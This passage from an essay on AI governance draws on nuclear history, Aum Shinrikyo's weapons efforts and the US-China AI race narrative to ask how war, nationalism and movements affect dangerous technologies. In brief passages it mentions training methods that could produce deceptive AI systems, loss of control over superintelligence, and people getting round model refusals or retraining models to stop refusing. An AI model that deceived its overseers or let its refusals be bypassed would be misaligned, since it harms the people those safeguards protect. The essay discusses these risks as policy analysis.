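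The same question came up in Germany. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that he had asked Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit and got no final answer. By Speer's account, Hitler disliked the idea but sometimes joked that scientists might set the globe on fire. Speer wrote this decades later and had a reputation to protect. If his account is right, the Nazi leadership heard about a possible global catastrophe and never settled whether it could happen. The Americans did settle the question, but as far as the record shows, they did so without asking their president.

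According to PC Gamer, the physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to do a similar calculation to estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. This estimate would depend much more on the judgement of whoever made it. Konopinski and his colleagues could put an upper limit on what they did not know by assuming that every collision caused a reaction, but nobody has a comparable upper limit for what a very capable AI system might do.

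### A race against a bomb that was not coming

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, the refugees whose 1940 calculation started serious British work on an atomic bomb, wanted the weapon mainly to deter a German one. Their memorandum, which Ord quotes, urged Britain to start making the bomb quickly, even if it didn't intend to attack anyone with it. Frisch later explained that the idea was fairly obvious and that some German scientists were probably working on it too.

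The fear was reasonable but proved mistaken. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on this case and the supposed American "missile gap" of the 1950s, notes that Germany decided against a full-scale project in 1942. American spending rose sharply at about the same time. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million in its first three years of atomic work and $1.8 billion in the next three. Ord finds it puzzling that Britain and the United States spied so little on the German programme, given that fear of it was a main reason for their own. He also notes that signs of the American effort slightly accelerated the German one.

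Nazi Germany never built an atomic bomb, but fear of what the Nazis would do with one helped persuade Britain and the United States to start their own projects. This is some of the clearest evidence that a movement can speed up a technology in a country it does not govern. A less hateful German government at war with Britain would have caused some of the same alarm, though perhaps not among the refugees who did much of the early persuading.

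In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Germany surrendered the following May, but the project did not slow down. Oppenheimer later said its scientists had never worked harder than in the weeks after the surrender. By then the project had other purposes. A bomb might end the war with Japan without an invasion that could kill far more people than the bombing would. It might also end the war before the Soviet Union could claim a share in occupying Japan. Ord quotes Leo Szilard's account that James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that July, said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

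### Three objections that changed little

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure started no debate. He later shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons.

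In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote the Franck Report, named after their chairman, James Franck, a German Nobel laureate who had resigned his post in 1933 in protest at the Nazi dismissals. The report predicted that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the bomb for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. It proposed first showing the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. But the committee advising on the bomb had already recommended using it on Japan without warning. Its scientific panel, which included Oppenheimer, Compton and Enrico Fermi, considered harmless demonstrations that month and reluctantly concluded that none would work.

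Szilard tried again on 17 July, the day after the first test. He and 69 others on the project signed a petition asking President Truman to weigh the danger of an arms race and not to use the bomb unless Japan had received detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition never reached him. According to Ord, its main result was that Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, took action against Szilard and fired many of the signatories.

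These efforts failed for partly different reasons, but the project's rules hindered all of them. In 1941 Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Because the work was secret, they could not appeal to Congress or the newspapers. The scientists also disagreed among themselves. Teller, for example, argued that using the bomb in war might show people how terrible it was and so make nuclear peace more likely.

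Scientists' influence also depended on timing. In 1940 Szilard could change events with a letter or a conversation. He persuaded Fermi not to publish results showing that graphite would work in a reactor, which probably helped to keep German scientists dependent on scarce heavy water. By 1945 the factories were running and the project could do without almost any individual scientist. The Soviet physicists who defended genetics had more influence because their government still needed them. AI researchers who plan to object only once a dangerous system is nearly finished may have as little influence as Szilard had by 1945, especially if AI is by then doing much of their work.

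### Plutonium under two kinds of government

The Soviet bomb project developed the same technology under a dictatorship. Its first plutonium reactor started up in June 1948 at Mayak, a secret complex in the southern Urals that prisoners had helped to build. The country was at peace, but Stalin wanted a bomb quickly. When metal parts in the reactor corroded in early 1949, managers had workers pull out tens of thousands of radioactive fuel pieces, partly by hand, and sort them for reuse rather than wait for fresh uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, took part in the work.

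In the worst years, workers in some parts of the plant received an average dose of around 1 sievert a year, about three times the project's limit and 50 times the usual limit for radiation workers today. Doctors eventually diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in more than a thousand workers. Between 1949 and 1956 the plant also discharged some 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers took their drinking water. The authorities moved about 7,500 people away, many of them years late, and did not tell them why.

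The American record was much better, but it still had serious failings. The plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state stored its most concentrated waste in underground tanks and kept its workers' radiation doses low. But it released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air, including some on purpose in a secret experiment in 1949. Nobody warned the families living downwind of the first bomb test. Doctors connected with the project injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, mostly without telling them what it was.

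War cannot explain the difference between the two countries, because the Americans had been more careful in wartime than the Soviets were in peacetime. Regime type is an obvious explanation, but the Soviet Union was also poorer, short of uranium, recovering from an invasion and behind in the race.

Britain helps to separate these causes because it was also behind and in a hurry. On 29 September 1957 a tank of waste exploded at Mayak. Less than two weeks later a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England, where managers were under pressure to produce material for a British hydrogen bomb. Within days the British government banned milk from an area of about 500 square kilometres. Newspapers covered the fire, although Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full inquiry report secret. After the Mayak explosion, the Soviet government evacuated about 10,000 people over two years. It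 did not publicly admit the explosion until 1989, although Zhores Medvedev, the exiled historian of the Lysenko affair, had revealed it in 1976.

Rivalry seems to have contributed to both accidents, while the form of government had more influence on how much routine exposure people suffered and whether they learned of it. Ideology's role is harder to see, because no communist doctrine required anyone to pour waste into a river. A dictator with an urgent deadline, prison labour and no free press could have done the same in the name of almost any cause.

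### What war does to research

The Manhattan Project was part of a much larger research effort. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the main American wartime research agency, gave companies and universities more than 2,200 contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices (Gross and Sampat, *America, Jump-Started*, 2023). At the height of the war the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or in recent years.

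To estimate the lasting effect, Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each one technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They measured how much of each cluster's patenting in the 1940s the agency had funded, and compared clusters that had received a lot with those that had received none. Both groups had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. Clusters with twice the agency share produced 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. The gains came mainly from new companies and researchers that had moved in around the firms and inventors who had done the war work.

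War can thus speed up a favoured technology for decades. But the study measures the effect of wartime funding, and the same money might have done as much in peacetime. The United States was also rich and out of reach of enemy bombers. The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939, but cut its priority sharply when Germany invaded in 1941, and by 1943 only about 20 scientists were working on it.

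War also cuts scientists off from one another. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the First World War, which split researchers into two camps, and the boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies that followed. It finds that after 1914, the output of scientists who had relied mainly on leading research from abroad fell relative to that of scientists who had relied mainly on leading research from their own country. Those who had relied on foreign research published less in top journals, did less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

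A war between the United States and China would probably lead governments to spend more on AI and cut researchers off from the other side's ideas, including findings about safety. If a Chinese laboratory discovered that a common training method produced deceptive systems, American developers might keep using it for months or years. The reverse could also happen.

### A war over Taiwan

AI depends on one island, Taiwan, which is a weakness that nuclear physics did not have. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, including those designed by the American company Nvidia. In 2025 TSMC took about 70% of worldwide revenue from contract chipmaking, and common estimates put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at around 90%. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its capacity is still in Taiwan.

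*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay that describes much of its content as speculation, predicts that a war in Taiwan would slow AI almost everywhere. Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. One report it cites estimates that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. Another discussion describes world processor production falling to its early-2000s level for perhaps 15 years.

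Existing chips would keep working, however. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and is adding 100 a year. If a war stopped 90% of new production, the total would still grow over the next year, but to 110 units instead of 200. Governments could also move chips from commercial services to a military project, so the most dangerous work might slow least.

It is less clear which side would gain. The United States and China both rely heavily on Taiwan, and Washington would almost certainly stop selling chips to an enemy. According to the essay, the United States might keep much of its lead, depending on how fast each country could expand its own factories. If the lead shrank, the race models suggest that the leader would become less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a country with a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5 takes full precautions. If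 war halves the lead and doubles the enmity, the country's safety level falls to 0.3.

The essay also considers what would happen if leaders already at war came to see advanced AI as decisive. It predicts attacks on chip factories and data centres, secret crash programmes, assassinations, and "little room for safety research" and even less for coordination. If both sides did enough damage, though, they might delay advanced AI considerably.

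The history of poison gas gives mixed evidence on whether wartime governments would keep limits they had agreed to. An international declaration of 1899 banned shells designed to spread it, yet both sides were using gas within a year of the outbreak of the First World War. In the Second World War, the European powers had large stocks but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, mostly because each expected retaliation. A limit on AI might survive in the same way if each side could see that the other was keeping it and could punish a breach. However, a secret training run would be harder to detect than a gas attack.

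A delay of 20 months could be valuable in peacetime, when researchers might use it to study how to control more capable systems. In a war, many of them would be working on weapons, cyberattacks or replacements for lost chips. The slowdown is the best argument that war would reduce the danger, but that argument is much weaker if nobody spends the extra time on safety.

### One secret project

War might also make AI safer by replacing many competing companies with a single government project. In the race models, fewer teams mean less pressure to cut corners, and one well-guarded laboratory might keep dangerous methods from spreading. The Manhattan Project brought scattered groups together and absorbed much of the British programme.

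That merger sped up the bomb's development. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States could have finished during the war without British help. Rather than searching slowly and deliberately for the best method, the centrally controlled project had so much money that it tried several ways of separating uranium at once and developed two quite different bombs, which the United States dropped three days apart. At its peak the project used only about 0.4% of US output, so a government that considered AI essential to victory could afford to spend much more.

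Secrecy was even less successful. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent physicists had vanished from the journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. Soviet spies later obtained about 10,000 pages of documents, which probably saved their country one to two years. One of the most valuable spies, Klaus Fuchs, reached Los Alamos as a member of the British team, so the merger that had removed Britain as a competitor also helped the Soviet Union become a stronger one. The first edition of the official public history even mentioned a problem with reactors that the censors had meant to hide. They deleted the sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two could tell that the problem was important.

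Researchers disagree about whether secrecy did any good. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them credits Szilard's early efforts with limited or ambiguous success. Another, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), warns that secrecy can damage an organization's decisions and the trust that cooperation needs.

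Attempts to avoid a nuclear arms race support that warning. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill refused. Soviet spies had already learned a great deal, so secrecy protected little and lost the Western allies whatever goodwill openness might have earned. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. According to Hatz, the plan failed partly because of secrecy, Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, domestic politics, and Soviet suspicion that it would make American dominance permanent.

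Defeat ended the German and Japanese programmes, which removed two competitors. But Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, and Stalin immediately expanded his project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, followed by Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

Ord applies this history to some people's plan to build powerful AI systems in secret first and work on safety just before the final step. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he expects key ideas to reach rivals within two months to two years, leaving the leader almost no time to spare. With AI, the delay could be even shorter. Soviet scientists who had the plans for a bomb still needed years to build reactors and make plutonium, but a government that stole a finished AI model could use it as soon as it had enough chips.

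## Revolutionary and apocalyptic movements with dangerous weapons

The American and British governments never came close to losing their wartime weapons projects to a political movement, but China's government had more trouble keeping control of its own. In 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test, Mao Zedong called on young people to root out "revisionists", or supposed traitors to communism, from the ruling party. Millions formed bands of Red Guards. The campaign, known as the Cultural Revolution, soon reached the weapons laboratories and the army.

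### The missile test of October 1966

On 27 October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas of its own territory, from Gansu province to western Xinjiang. The warhead exploded there as planned, with the force of about 12,000 tons of TNT. Nie Rongzhen, the general who ran the nuclear programme, later wrote that the consequences of a failure would have been "too ghastly to contemplate".

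Mark Stokes, in a chapter of *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), attributes the test to revolutionary zeal. He writes that radical calls to speed up the programme had inspired the Second Artillery, China's new missile force, and that some people believed the launch was unauthorized. An American journalist later wrote that Red Guards had launched the missile themselves.

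Kulacki (2015), in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, rejects both versions. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired the meeting that approved the test on 11 March 1966, before the Cultural Revolution began. Mao authorized the test and Nie supervised it. Stokes's only source for the claim is an extract from Nie's memoirs, which according to Kulacki describes a careful process leading to Mao's authorization. The leaders also had a strategic reason to hurry. China had dropped a nuclear bomb from an aircraft in 1965, but American or Soviet fighters could easily have shot its bombers down. The United States had tested a missile over the open ocean, but China had no way to do so. Zhou admitted at the March meeting that if the worst happened, it would be a crime against the Chinese people.

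Kulacki also argues that the leaders expected the Red Guards to delay the test, not speed it up. Red Guards were commandeering trains all over China, and managers at the plant in Qinghai province that stored the warheads begged Zhou to keep the Guards off the train to the test site.

Kulacki has the better case. His sources are official Chinese histories, and he concedes that nobody outside the government can check them against the archives, but the story of a Red Guard launch has no source at all. Senior officials who understood the danger and feared two stronger rivals seem to have chosen the riskiest thing China did with a nuclear weapon in those years. This supports the view that competition between states matters more than belief, although China's quarrel with the Soviet Union was partly about communist doctrine.

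### Factions in the weapons plant

Stokes's account of the fighting inside the programme does not depend on the disputed test. In September 1966 engineers at the Qinghai plant split into rival factions. The following January, Mao's nephew led a radical group from a military institute that tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and Nie gave orders to intercept it. Radicals, some of them from the weapons plant, also occupied a newspaper office in the provincial capital, and on 23 February 1967 soldiers stormed it and killed 169 civilians.

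The radicals' opponents also saw the weapons as a source of power. Wang Enmao, the military commander in Xinjiang, threatened in February to seize the nuclear test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards.

Nie and Zhou tried to keep politics out of the programme. At Nie's request, Zhou banned wall posters and mass protests at the nuclear complex, along with "struggle sessions", in which crowds denounced supposed enemies of the revolution. In March 1967 he imposed martial law on Qinghai and put the army in charge of the plant. China tested its first hydrogen bomb on 17 June, less than three years after its first atomic bomb. These protections worked well enough that the movement did little to slow the most important weapon.

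Rival groups tried to take over China's nuclear sites, but Stokes gives no example of an unauthorized group getting hold of a warhead. One safeguard was that a separate organization kept the warheads, and the missile force had no control over them in peacetime. By 1969 the government had begun moving the main stockpile to tunnels in the mountains of Shaanxi province. Stokes suggests that the unrest contributed to the move, but notes that surveyors had identified the area as a possible site in 1958 and that fear of a Soviet attack may also explain it. He thinks the experience left China with a lasting preference for keeping warheads secure over keeping them ready to fire.

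Political crises can endanger nuclear weapons even when no revolutionary movement is involved. In April 1961, French generals attempted a coup in Algeria while a nuclear device was at a test site in the Sahara. The test went ahead during the coup, and historians still disagree about how much the coup affected its timing.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans gives Nie much of the credit for China's success. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) discusses his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, which argues that weapons projects succeed when rulers leave scientists alone. All seven countries that seriously tried to build a bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in an average of seven years. Since 1970 only three out of ten have succeeded, and they took an average of 17 years. Hymans attributes much of the decline to rulers who interfered for personal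 or political reasons. In China, Nie protected the bomb scientists from interference, but rulers interfered heavily in a project to launch missiles from submarines, and it did badly.

Two reviewers doubt that regime type explains so much. Gaurav Kampani points out that the submarine missile took nearly two more decades after Mao's era ended, and that politicians interfered more in Mao's bomb project than in Saddam Hussein's, which failed. Matthew Fuhrmann adds that Stalin's bomb project was the second most efficient in history. Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies, which an exceptional manager can overcome. If so, it is hard to predict how much a movement would slow an AI programme, because the result could depend on whether the programme had a protector like Nie.

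### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, tried to make its own weapons without state support. Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, started it as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. In 1985 he predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help avert. He later taught that the apocalypse was inevitable and only they would survive, and finally that they should bring it about. By 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan.

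*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the most detailed account of Aum's weapons work and draws on interviews with imprisoned members, some of them on death row. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarizes the findings and describes how the group's violence escalated. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had other members secretly dispose of the body. Members then killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and later killed a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. After that defeat, its aim apparently changed from surviving the apocalypse to starting it.

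Aum first tried to make botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison. It produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid, which had no effect on mice or on a member who fell into a tank of it. Members sprayed it anyway, near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill and the police did not notice. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, but they had only a vaccine strain. They had hoped to make it lethal by genetic engineering, which they almost certainly lacked the skill to do. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the 1995 attack.

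The chemical programme was more successful. According to the encyclopedia entry *Aum Supreme Truth (AUM)*, Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry, took charge of it in March 1993 and had made the nerve agent sarin by the end of the year. In June 1994 a sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto killed seven people. On 20 March 1995 Aum members released sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured.

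### Whether devotion helped

Aum's followers gave it money, staff and secrecy. It had about two dozen properties in Japan and could spend millions of dollars on weapons. A congressional report posted by the Federation of American Scientists lists an organic chemist, a physicist and a former space agency researcher among its recruits. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members often worked in the weapons buildings without knowing what the buildings were for. Each crime made it harder for the inner circle to leave, because they all had something to hide.

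Devotion probably helped Aum Shinrikyō most by keeping it going through years of failures that might have discouraged people who only wanted money or political concessions. Followers even came to revere sarin. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that Asahara mentioned the nerve agent in sermons and that the group had songs praising it as sacred.

The same devotion seems to have damaged the group's judgement. Asahara's whims set its priorities, and members spent time planning giant mirrors in space and searching Nikola Tesla's archives for earthquake machines. Aum went ahead with the attack even after the mice survived, when a competent laboratory would have stopped to find out why. Asahara eventually attributed the failures to American warnings about biological terrorism, which he decided were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Secrecy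 also hindered the work. Aum apparently avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate suppliers because it feared that the police could trace them, so it had to use worse material.

It is less clear that Aum valued loyalty over skill. Tsuchiya was both devoted and qualified. The head of the biological programme had trained in veterinary medicine and virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. He may still have been the best person available inside a closed group, rather than someone chosen over better candidates.

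The technology explains much of the difference between the two programmes. In *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (CNAS, 2011), Danzig explained that biological work requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's persistence therefore produced results only when it turned to a weapon its members had the skills to make. Bleek warns against generalizing from such an odd group. Its history shows that an apocalyptic movement can attract scientists and attempt mass murder, but not how often that happens.

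### Iran's interrupted programme

The Iranian revolution stopped Iran's nuclear programme for a few years. The Shah, the country's pro-American monarch, had planned about 20 nuclear power reactors, and a West German company was building the first two at Bushehr on the Persian Gulf. The revolutionaries who took power in February 1979 suspended most of this work. Many of them saw the reactors as an extravagance that made Iran dependent on the West.

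Disruption stalled Iran's reactors at least as much as doctrine did. The German company had stopped work in January, before the old government fell, amid strikes and unpaid bills. Many of Iran's nuclear specialists then left the country. Even a new government enthusiastic about nuclear power would have struggled to finish the reactors on time.

The revolutionaries' objections were also temporary. Iraq invaded in 1980 and later used chemical weapons against Iranian troops. By the middle of the decade, Iran was expanding its nuclear research again and had secretly begun work on enriching uranium, which can provide fuel for reactors or material for bombs. War and the need for electricity are more likely reasons for the change than a loss of revolutionary faith, because Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who had led the revolution, was still in charge.

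The revolution's damage to Iran's nuclear expertise may have lasted longer than the revolutionaries' objections to the technology. In the roundtable on Hymans's book, Kampani wrote in 2013 that Iran was still struggling to master enrichment after nearly 25 years. But foreign export controls and sabotage also slowed the programme, and nobody can say how much of the delay came from the revolution. For AI, the case suggests that the upheaval of a revolution might delay a programme, but a movement that initially dislikes a technology may drop its objections once it is at war.

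### Fear, pride and the decision to build a bomb

Many governments with dangerous neighbours have never tried to build nuclear weapons. Hymans (2006), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that the leaders who decide to build them are "oppositional nationalists", who see their nation as naturally opposed to a particular foreign enemy and as that enemy's equal or superior. The opposition produces fear, and the sense of equality produces pride.

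In the book's second chapter, *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, Hymans explains why a leader needs both fear and pride to decide to build the bomb. Fear makes threats look larger, simplifies a leader's thinking and creates an urge to act quickly, but a frightened leader who lacks pride would rather rely on an ally's nuclear protection. Pride makes the leader believe that the nation can build the bomb alone and will avoid accidents. Leaders who are proud but not afraid might want advanced nuclear technology, but they see no need for a weapon. Hymans thinks that an oppositional nationalist coming to power is almost enough to cause a decision to build the bomb, provided that the country has some nuclear experience, the leader controls the state, and the country and its rival are in close contact.

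He tested this on two countries that built the bomb, France and India, and two that could have but did not, Argentina and Australia. He used leaders' speeches to measure how they saw their nations, and archives and interviews to trace their decisions. He had expected to confirm that Argentina's military government of 1976 to 1983 had sought a bomb, but a box of secret papers in an official's basement persuaded him that it never had.

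Hymans (2021) recalls in *Identity, Emotions, and Nuclear Proliferation* that the first version of his theory relied on fear and hatred of an enemy. Australia did not fit, because every prime minister from Robert Menzies to William McMahon feared Asian communism, but only John Gorton pushed hard for a bomb. He added pride to the theory on his flight out of Sydney. Because Australia helped shape the theory, it cannot be an independent test of it. Argentina and India are better tests because Hymans studied them afterwards.

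Hymans dates India's decision to acquire nuclear weapons to 1998, when it openly tested them under Atal Bihari Vajpayee, but India had already exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974. He accepts that the date is open to question, and an earlier date would mean that a different leader made the decision. Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008), in *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, praise Hymans's book but find that he tends to overinterpret his evidence. They review it alongside Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics*, which explains nuclear choices mainly by the economic outlook of the ruling coalition. Four countries are too few to settle which explanation is better.

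If Hymans is right, nationalism can drive a country to build a dangerous weapon even without a mass movement. France was a parliamentary democracy when it decided to build the bomb in 1954, and Hymans insists that oppositional nationalists are no crazier than other leaders. A movement would matter mainly by bringing an oppositional nationalist to power or keeping one there. That leader might hurry an AI programme out of fear, underestimate the risk of accidents out of pride, and refuse to rely on an agreement with the enemy.

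Most leaders who could have built nuclear weapons did not want them enough to do so. AI can also make money, cure diseases and run offices, so governments and companies have plenty of reasons to develop it even without the fear and pride that Hymans thinks drive leaders to seek the bomb. His theory may be more useful for predicting which leaders would order a crash military programme.

### What would be different with AI

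Nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, and Aum needed bacteria, chemicals and buildings. Training one of the most capable AI models also takes scarce equipment, mainly huge numbers of advanced chips, which puts it beyond most movements that do not control a state or a large company. Using an existing model takes far less equipment. A model is also much easier to steal than a warhead, because a thief can copy it and leave the original. Zhou could protect China's warheads by guarding a train and retaking a factory. If a faction occupied an AI laboratory for one night and copied its best model, retaking the building would not recover the copy.

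AI could also provide skills that a movement lacks. Aum's biologists needed an experienced colleague to tell them what they were doing wrong, but they could not consult one without risking exposure. An AI model that anyone can rent might provide some of that advice. Written advice would not fully replace laboratory practice, which was much of what Aum lacked. AI would probably help more with cyberattacks or propaganda, which can be done entirely on a computer.

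On the other hand, an AI model may refuse to help. Asahara bound his inner circle to him by involving its members in crimes, but there is no obvious way to do the same with a model trained to refuse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also look for suspicious requests and report them. A group that avoided suppliers of bacteria for fear of being traced might avoid such a service too.

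These protections depend on someone outside the movement controlling the model. Users sometimes find ways around refusals, and people who have their own copy of a model can often retrain it to stop refusing. A movement that governs a country can order its engineers to build a model that obeys from the start. Refusals are therefore a better defence against a group like Aum than against a government like Mao's.

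## Governments, nationalism and control of AI

Politicians in the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, describe AI as a contest between nations, and both governments have made rules about the political content of AI models. Neither country is going through anything like the Cultural Revolution. National rivalry and ideological capture are easy to confuse. A government that wants its country to have the strongest AI may not care what that AI says about history or politics, and a government may impose a doctrine on AI whether or not it has a rival.

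### The race as an argument against regulation

American politicians often argue that rules on AI would help China. Announcing a 2025 Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style regulations. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules now, wins the race, and deals with the problems later from a position of strength. The argument has affected policy. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked his predecessor's order on AI safeguards. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, though it never took effect.

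Politicians in both parties fear losing to China. In his farewell address, Joe Biden asked for safeguards but insisted that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Companies made the same case in submissions to the government in 2025. OpenAI argued that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Even Anthropic, which emphasizes safety more than most of its competitors, urged the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers" to rapid deployment.

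Abiri accepts, for the sake of argument, that beating rivals matters, but argues that deregulation would achieve this only if a lead in AI lasted, rules slowed developers substantially, and the extra speed added more to national security than the lost safeguards took away. Abiri doubts all three conditions. The measured performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Rules can also help companies by making their legal duties clear. A model that helps anyone make a biological weapon also endangers the country that built it.

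The point about weapons is the most convincing, because it holds whoever is ahead. The evidence that rules cost little comes largely from studies of environmental regulation, and AI may be different. The shrinking gap is also ambiguous, because a small difference in test scores may still represent several months of work, which could matter a great deal if AI is speeding up its own development.

### How companies promoted the race story

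Some people who warn about a race also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarizes research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, one of whom wrote the article. They trace American fears to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, while facing a scandal over users' data, Facebook's head Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

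Defence contractors used the same warning to ask for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and two of the companies that had lobbied for an increase, Palantir and Scale AI, won large contracts. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive published a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the government that year, in support of measures ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules.

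A claim can be true even if companies benefit from it. Some of these people plainly believe what they say, and China did publish the 2017 plan. The stronger part of the argument is about what China has done since. Its main national AI strategy, AI+, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its latest five-year plan mentions general AI only cautiously. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need to do.

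This evidence has limits. A government with a secret programme would leave it out of its published plans, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. China also has fewer advanced chips, which may be why it emphasises practical uses. Even so, a large project would be hard to keep secret, since it would need huge data centres and many of the country's best engineers.

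American officials have also used the race to justify opposite policies. Many in the Biden administration thought AGI was close and that the first country to build it would dominate the others, so they restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Several of Trump's advisers rejected that view and wanted the whole world, including China, to depend on American technology. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by allowing some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. They take this as a sign that the United States has not been racing consistently either.

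The story of an AI race can do harm even if it is wrong. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 begins by saying the United States is in a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that the plan came out during an AI conference in Shanghai, where one Chinese participant said its wording made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. This is only one person's remark, but it illustrates how nationalist language in one country can weaken supporters of limits in another.

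### Proposals for a national project

If governments really believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, they would probably build it themselves. In 2017, according to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. The idea gained official backing in 2024, when the congressional commission on China recommended that America start its own Manhattan Project.

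The nearest thing so far to a government project to build AGI is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform and use it to train AI for research in fields such as energy, biotechnology and materials. Although the order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, the mission does not aim to build AGI, take over private laboratories or make their work secret. The most advanced American models still come from competing companies, so race models that assume many rival teams describe the present situation better than those that assume one team per country.

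### The case for staying ahead

The rivalry between the United States and China is real, even if it is exaggerated. In 2018 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told senior officials to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips. China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country", evidently the United States, of seeking technological hegemony. Abiri finds a similar dynamic in Beijing and Washington. This fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's account if China is competing hard in chips, industry and military uses of AI without trying to reach superintelligence first.

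Falling behind could also be dangerous, because a government with much stronger AI might break into its rivals' networks, outmatch their armies or dictate terms to them. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic investor presentation predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". People can worry about falling behind China without hating it, simply because they think an unaccountable government should not have such power.

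Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead makes AI safer, because a country that is comfortably ahead can give up some of its lead to do alignment research. Rendall and colleagues reply that the American government might not use its lead for safety, and that a lead would not remove the dangers of a Chinese attack and an American dictator, which Katzke and Futerman describe.

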